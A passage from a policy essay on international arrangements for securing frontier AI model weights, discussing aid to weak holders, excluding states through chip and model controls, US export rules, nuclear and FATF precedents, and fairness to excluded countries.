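Aid may also reward neglect, among allies as much as rivals. In the example of states A and B, B's true ratio of benefit to cost is 3⅓. If B convinced A that the ratio was only 2, A would think it had to cover 92.5 per cent of B's costs instead of 87.5. A company might put off an expensive upgrade if it expected a government to pay for it later. Donors can reduce this problem by helping only with improvements beyond an agreed minimum, and by requiring recipients to pay a growing share. They would find it harder to carry out a threat to withdraw aid, because leaving the weak holder exposed would endanger the donors too.

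The most serious objection is that the recipient may later defect. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could let Chinese developers "drive faster and more dangerously". The comparison is especially apt for weight security under a graded floor, where a laboratory must reach SL4 before it may run certain dangerous models, because helping a rival reach SL4 would also help it qualify to run them. If the rival later left the agreement, it would keep both the models and the defences. The danger is smaller under a halt, since better security would not entitle anyone to build a stronger model. Allies can also change sides. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in 1967, twelve years before the revolution.

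RAND points out that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up, though it accepts that there is some truth in the reply that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. The possible value of a short lead is a good reason to withhold anything that would also make models more capable, but a weaker reason to withhold advice on locks, staff access or outgoing data, which does little to help anyone train a better model.

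When one rival helps another, most of these drawbacks are smaller if the help aims only at SL3. The methods for reaching SL3 are already widely known, and they would do less to keep out the helper's own intelligence service. The two governments also have a common interest in stopping criminals and terrorists. Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that, before the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury officials signalled that Trump and Xi would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors". IFP suggests using the US–China AI dialogue to draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress. The guidelines could include a short section on keeping weights away from criminals, which would not require either side to show the other its data centres.

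## Excluding those who cannot meet the floor

If a state cannot protect frontier weights even with help, the other parties may decide that it should not have them, but they can withhold only what they supply. A *dependent* holder gets its models from foreign developers or its chips from foreign factories, and those suppliers can refuse to deliver. An *independent* holder trains frontier models itself, on chips that it already has or can make. Expelling it from the agreement leaves its models in its data centres, as easy to steal as before, and the other parties lose whatever influence the agreement gave them over its security.

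The United States is an independent holder. China comes close, since it trains its own models and makes some of its own chips, though its companies still want American chips. A country that only hosts data centres for American developers is dependent. France is in between, because Mistral trains its own models on foreign chips. Withholding weights from France would achieve little, but withholding chips would slow Mistral over several years.

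Dependent holders can also become independent, and exclusion gives them a reason to try. In the earlier example of five holders, the weak one had a 30 per cent chance of a theft each year. Suppose it is dependent, and the others can either help it halve that risk or take its copy away. If they take the copy, the state has a chance q of building its own model, equally attractive to thieves and behind the same weak defences. The average risk at that site is then 0.30q, compared with 0.15 if the others help, so exclusion is safer only if q is below one-half. If help could reduce the risk to 2 per cent, q would have to be below one in fifteen. This comparison slightly understates the case for exclusion, because a model built alone would take years and would probably be less capable.

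### Forms of exclusion

| Form | What it prevents | What the excluded state can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No copies of closed weights | Theft of other countries' models from its sites | Train its own models, if it has the chips |
| No advanced chips | Large new training runs, after a delay | Use its old chips, or rent, smuggle or make others |
| Remote use in place of a copy | Theft from its sites, while its people keep using the model | Distil the model |
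| Fewer holders everywhere | Theft from any site that closes | Share a site with other states |

A developer can withhold copies of its models from a country by not running them in that country's data centres. It has to decide this in advance, because a site that has held the weights might keep a copy. The country will find the refusal much easier to accept if it can still use the models remotely.

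Withholding chips is slower and affects far more people. A country's hospitals and universities need chips as well as its careless laboratory does.

Reducing the number of holders everywhere lowers the combined risk without singling out one state as untrustworthy. The strong parties would have to close some of their own sites too, and their companies would probably object.

### Chips in return for compliance

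In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states that accept the IAEA's safeguards. Parties could export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with common safeguards. The safeguards would grow out of national rules on frontier AI, including rules for protecting model weights, which Belfield suggests could use RAND's security levels. A state that failed could buy chips again once it complied.

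Belfield would introduce the scheme in four stages. Companies would first record the identity and owner of each advanced chip in a registry. Reports from six firms might be enough for this. Auditors would then check that nobody had diverted the chips. Later, manufacturers would build in security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location. The parties would not withhold chips from states outside the scheme until the last stage.

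The threat could work because chips go out of date so quickly that a state can't stockpile enough to stay competitive. A few governments could also carry it out alone, since companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. Belfield thinks these governments would not want to supply a "compute haven", a state that attracts developers with lax rules, because doing so would undercut their security and their industries.

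Belfield concedes that withholding chips encourages smuggling, home-grown chips and training methods that need less computing power. He replies that American export controls already do this, and that in 2024 most assessments found little smuggling. That reply looks weaker now that American officials believe DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled chips. Belfield also expects the agency to begin without China. The scheme would then put pressure on importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but it would not cover most of the closed frontier weights held outside the United States. He argues that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the existing controls do not.

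The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues makes access to chips depend on membership instead of good security. Only parties could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter, because a state could join, build factories, and then leave with years of production ahead of it. A party could buy such equipment only if the Executive Council agreed, after considering the risk that the buyer would divert it or withdraw from the agreement.

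Under these articles, a party that guarded its weights badly could keep buying chips as long as it accepted monitoring. To enforce a security floor this way, the drafters would have to make failing to meet it grounds for refusing sales.

Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside party states, though Scher and colleagues say the parties could ban this too. In a separate essay on states that stay out, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says members would get access to shared computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay less of the cost. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services, sanctions, and possibly sabotage if they pursued superintelligence. A party that withdrew would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. That might work for clusters, which are hard to hide, but a departing state could easily keep its model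 weights.

### The American diffusion rule

The US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion is the closest any government has come to exclusion on this scale. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office, and it sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no limits | Companies based there could hold them, with security conditions |
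| Most other countries, including India, Poland and Singapore | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies | Licence required, with refusal likely |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau | Refused | Refused |

The controls on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, so they covered only models that a thief could not match by downloading an open one.

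Companies that wanted the larger allowances had to meet a security floor of strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting. The rule also limited how far frontier computing could spread. An approved company from the top group could build in most of the world, but it had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in top-group countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country.

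The groups reflected alliances and the risk of diversion more than actual security. A Polish laboratory would have come under a national cap even if it was more secure than a British one, which would have had almost unlimited access to chips. Poland and Switzerland were among the countries that complained, and Nvidia warned that the rule would drive customers to Chinese suppliers.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It objected to the burden on companies and to the damage from giving dozens of friendly countries second-class status. The episode is good evidence that allies strongly resist being ranked, but it does not show whether the security conditions would have worked.

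### American controls in late 2026

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally buy. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed International sold such access. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

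Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, "significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance. An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the threshold is

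12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

At full speed, that many chips would take about fifteen days to perform the 10^24 operations that the MIRI draft forbids. Like the draft's limit on clusters, the rule would hinder frontier training far more than it would hinder running a stolen model.

The November rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the separate export category for closed weights. The government has instead restricted access to particular models. Its June directive to Anthropic covered foreigners both abroad and inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern, which the company understood to be a way around one model's safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June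 after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

These controls restrict who uses chips and models, rather than addressing how well a site protects weights, which is the concern of the weakest-link argument. Under the November rule, an American company with poor security can get chips for a data centre in Singapore without the new country licence, while a Singaporean company with good security needs one. The unpublished licensing system for models may take security into account.

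### How the United States shut Britain out

The United States once excluded Britain, its closest ally, from nuclear weapons technology that the two had developed together. In 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Britain shared the committee's report with Washington. The American project soon overtook the British one, and by early 1943 American officials were restricting what they told the British. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored cooperation that August in the Quebec Agreement. British scientists, including Klaus Fuchs, then joined the work at Los Alamos. In September 1944 the two leaders privately agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

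In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with evidence of a spy ring. The story became public in February 1946, while Congress was debating who should control atomic energy. In March, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on atomic research in Canada and given the Soviets samples of uranium. Senators tightened the secrecy provisions of their bill. On 1 August 1946 President Harry Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which ended nearly all sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain.

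The spy cases made the law stricter, but the United States had other motives for ending the partnership. American officials had been reluctant to share since 1943, partly because they suspected Britain of wanting the technology for its post-war industry. Many members of Congress wanted to preserve the American monopoly, and most of them knew nothing of the wartime promises. The bill's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

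Fuchs's case helped to prolong the break, but it played no part in the 1946 Act, which passed more than three years before he was exposed. The two governments had agreed on a limited exchange of information in January 1948, and after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949 they discussed a much closer partnership. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, police arrested him on 2 February, and the talks collapsed. The talks were already in difficulty because Washington wanted most weapons production to take place in America and many in Congress opposed any sharing.

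Britain secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It tested one off Western Australia on 3 October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which made the United States more eager to pool scientific work with its allies. Congress amended the Act to allow the sharing of weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain qualified because it had built its own weapons after the United States refused to help, and the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958.

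Exclusion therefore failed to prevent a new nuclear power. It would not have stopped all the leaks either, because two Americans at Los Alamos, David Greenglass and Theodore Hall, also passed secrets to the Soviets. But Britain came out of the war with access to uranium and scientists who had worked on the bomb. Few countries that lack frontier AI today have comparable advantages, and they would need a continuing supply of chips that almost nobody can make. For a country that already had the chips and engineers, the six years Britain took would be very slow.

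### Graded pressure and the grey list

Parties can also put pressure on a state without cutting it off. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, cannot fine anyone. It compares each country's laws and practices with 40 common standards. If it finds serious gaps, it can put the country on its "grey list" and agree with it on a plan with deadlines. FATF reviews progress three times a year and sends a team to check the reforms before removing the country from the list. It recommends much harsher treatment for North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, which are on a separate blacklist.

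Banks may still do business with a grey-listed country, but they tend to ask more questions and charge more. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing economies and estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. That is a large effect for a list that carries no formal penalties. Some of it may reflect other problems that both worried investors and led to the listing, although they tried to control for these.

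Most countries that FATF lists do reform, at least on paper. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to make financing terrorism a crime. By early 2024 FATF had publicly listed more than 100 countries and removed about three-quarters of them. Enforcing the new laws is harder. FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its standards into law or regulation, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but results lagged well behind. Pakistan has been on the grey list three times since 2008.

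Similar pressure to secure weights could begin with a private warning. If nothing improved, suppliers could stop providing new models, then new chips, and restrict remote use only as a last resort. This should work best on holders that depend on these suppliers, because they have the most to lose. It may not work on others, since North Korea and Iran have stayed on the blacklist for years despite losing most of their access to international finance.

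Copying FATF too closely would be a mistake. FATF publishes its lists because banks need to see them, but thieves could use a public list of badly guarded AI sites to choose targets. FATF can also give a country two or three years to reform because a little more money laundering in the meantime is tolerable, whereas even one theft of a frontier model may not be. The host should therefore have to lock away the most dangerous weights until it has fixed the problems.

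### What excluded states may do instead

The June directive lasted less than three weeks, but it showed allies that they could lose a frontier model overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such restrictions will encourage countries to develop their own models. It cites a new European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British industrial group, including BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. These plans had other causes as well. Each one that succeeds will create at least one more set of weights to guard, and every extra holder adds risk even if its defences are good.

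Other countries may turn to Chinese models. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme is building on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. MacCarthy doubts that Washington could persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones might vanish for undisclosed reasons. A country that switches to open-weight models has no secret weights to lose, but American suppliers can no longer use the threat of exclusion to improve its behaviour, because it has stopped depending on them.

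Excluded states may also buy stolen copies, as A. Q. Khan's customers bought stolen centrifuge designs. The more a state needs a model that nobody will sell it, the more it will pay a thief. A government that can legally use the best model remotely has less reason to buy a stolen copy, though it would still want one for work that it had to hide from the supplier.

Expelling a member for careless security could turn it into a place where others evade the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that members have to spend resources monitoring states outside an agreement, and that a member could secretly move forbidden research to an outsider's territory. Researchers might also emigrate there.

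### Haves and have-nots

An excluded government may regard the agreement as a cartel. India has objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on these grounds for decades. Under the treaty, only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all others are expected to give up such weapons. After India's tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". He argued that if nuclear weapons were as dangerous as their owners said, they were dangerous whichever country had them, and that the nuclear powers showed little sign of giving them up.

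A government shut out of frontier AI could say much the same. The leading American companies have had embarrassing security lapses of their own, and no one has shown that these companies can stop a capable state. Yet the US government would help decide who else could be trusted. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. That position would be awkward for China if it later led such a group with the United States.

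Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements could hinder the use of AI to reduce poverty and perpetuate old inequalities between countries, and that a few governments could end up deciding for everyone. They wrote soon after the American restrictions of January 2025, which they thought might divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

A security floor is easier to defend than a fixed list of members, because any state can qualify and powerful states face the same test. In practice, though, many countries could not afford SL4, and without help to reach it they would be excluded as fully as if the agreement had barred them by name.

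Remote access addresses part of the objection. Most of a model's benefits come from using it, and a doctor in a country with no frontier data centre can use the same model as a doctor in California. Belfield wants his agency to promote access and share benefits as well as enforce safeguards. The MIRI proposals offer members supervised computing power for approved uses.

A remote user depends on the host, which can read sensitive questions, raise the price or cut off the service. The agreement could limit that power by requiring notice before a cut-off, published reasons and a right of appeal, and by guaranteeing each country more than one supplier. It would still have to allow emergency suspensions, so that a government could act against a user who was planning an attack.

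Nuclear diplomats faced a similar problem with reactor fuel. A country that fears losing its supply has a reason to enrich its own uranium, and the same plant can make material for a bomb. The IAEA therefore keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which eligible countries can buy if their normal supply fails for political reasons. Under an AI agreement, a neutral body could run a frontier model as a similar backup. This would add one more site to guard. But even with a 2 per cent annual risk of theft, the site would reduce the total risk if it led three countries not to open equally secure sites of their own, which together would have a 5.9 per cent chance of at least one theft a year.
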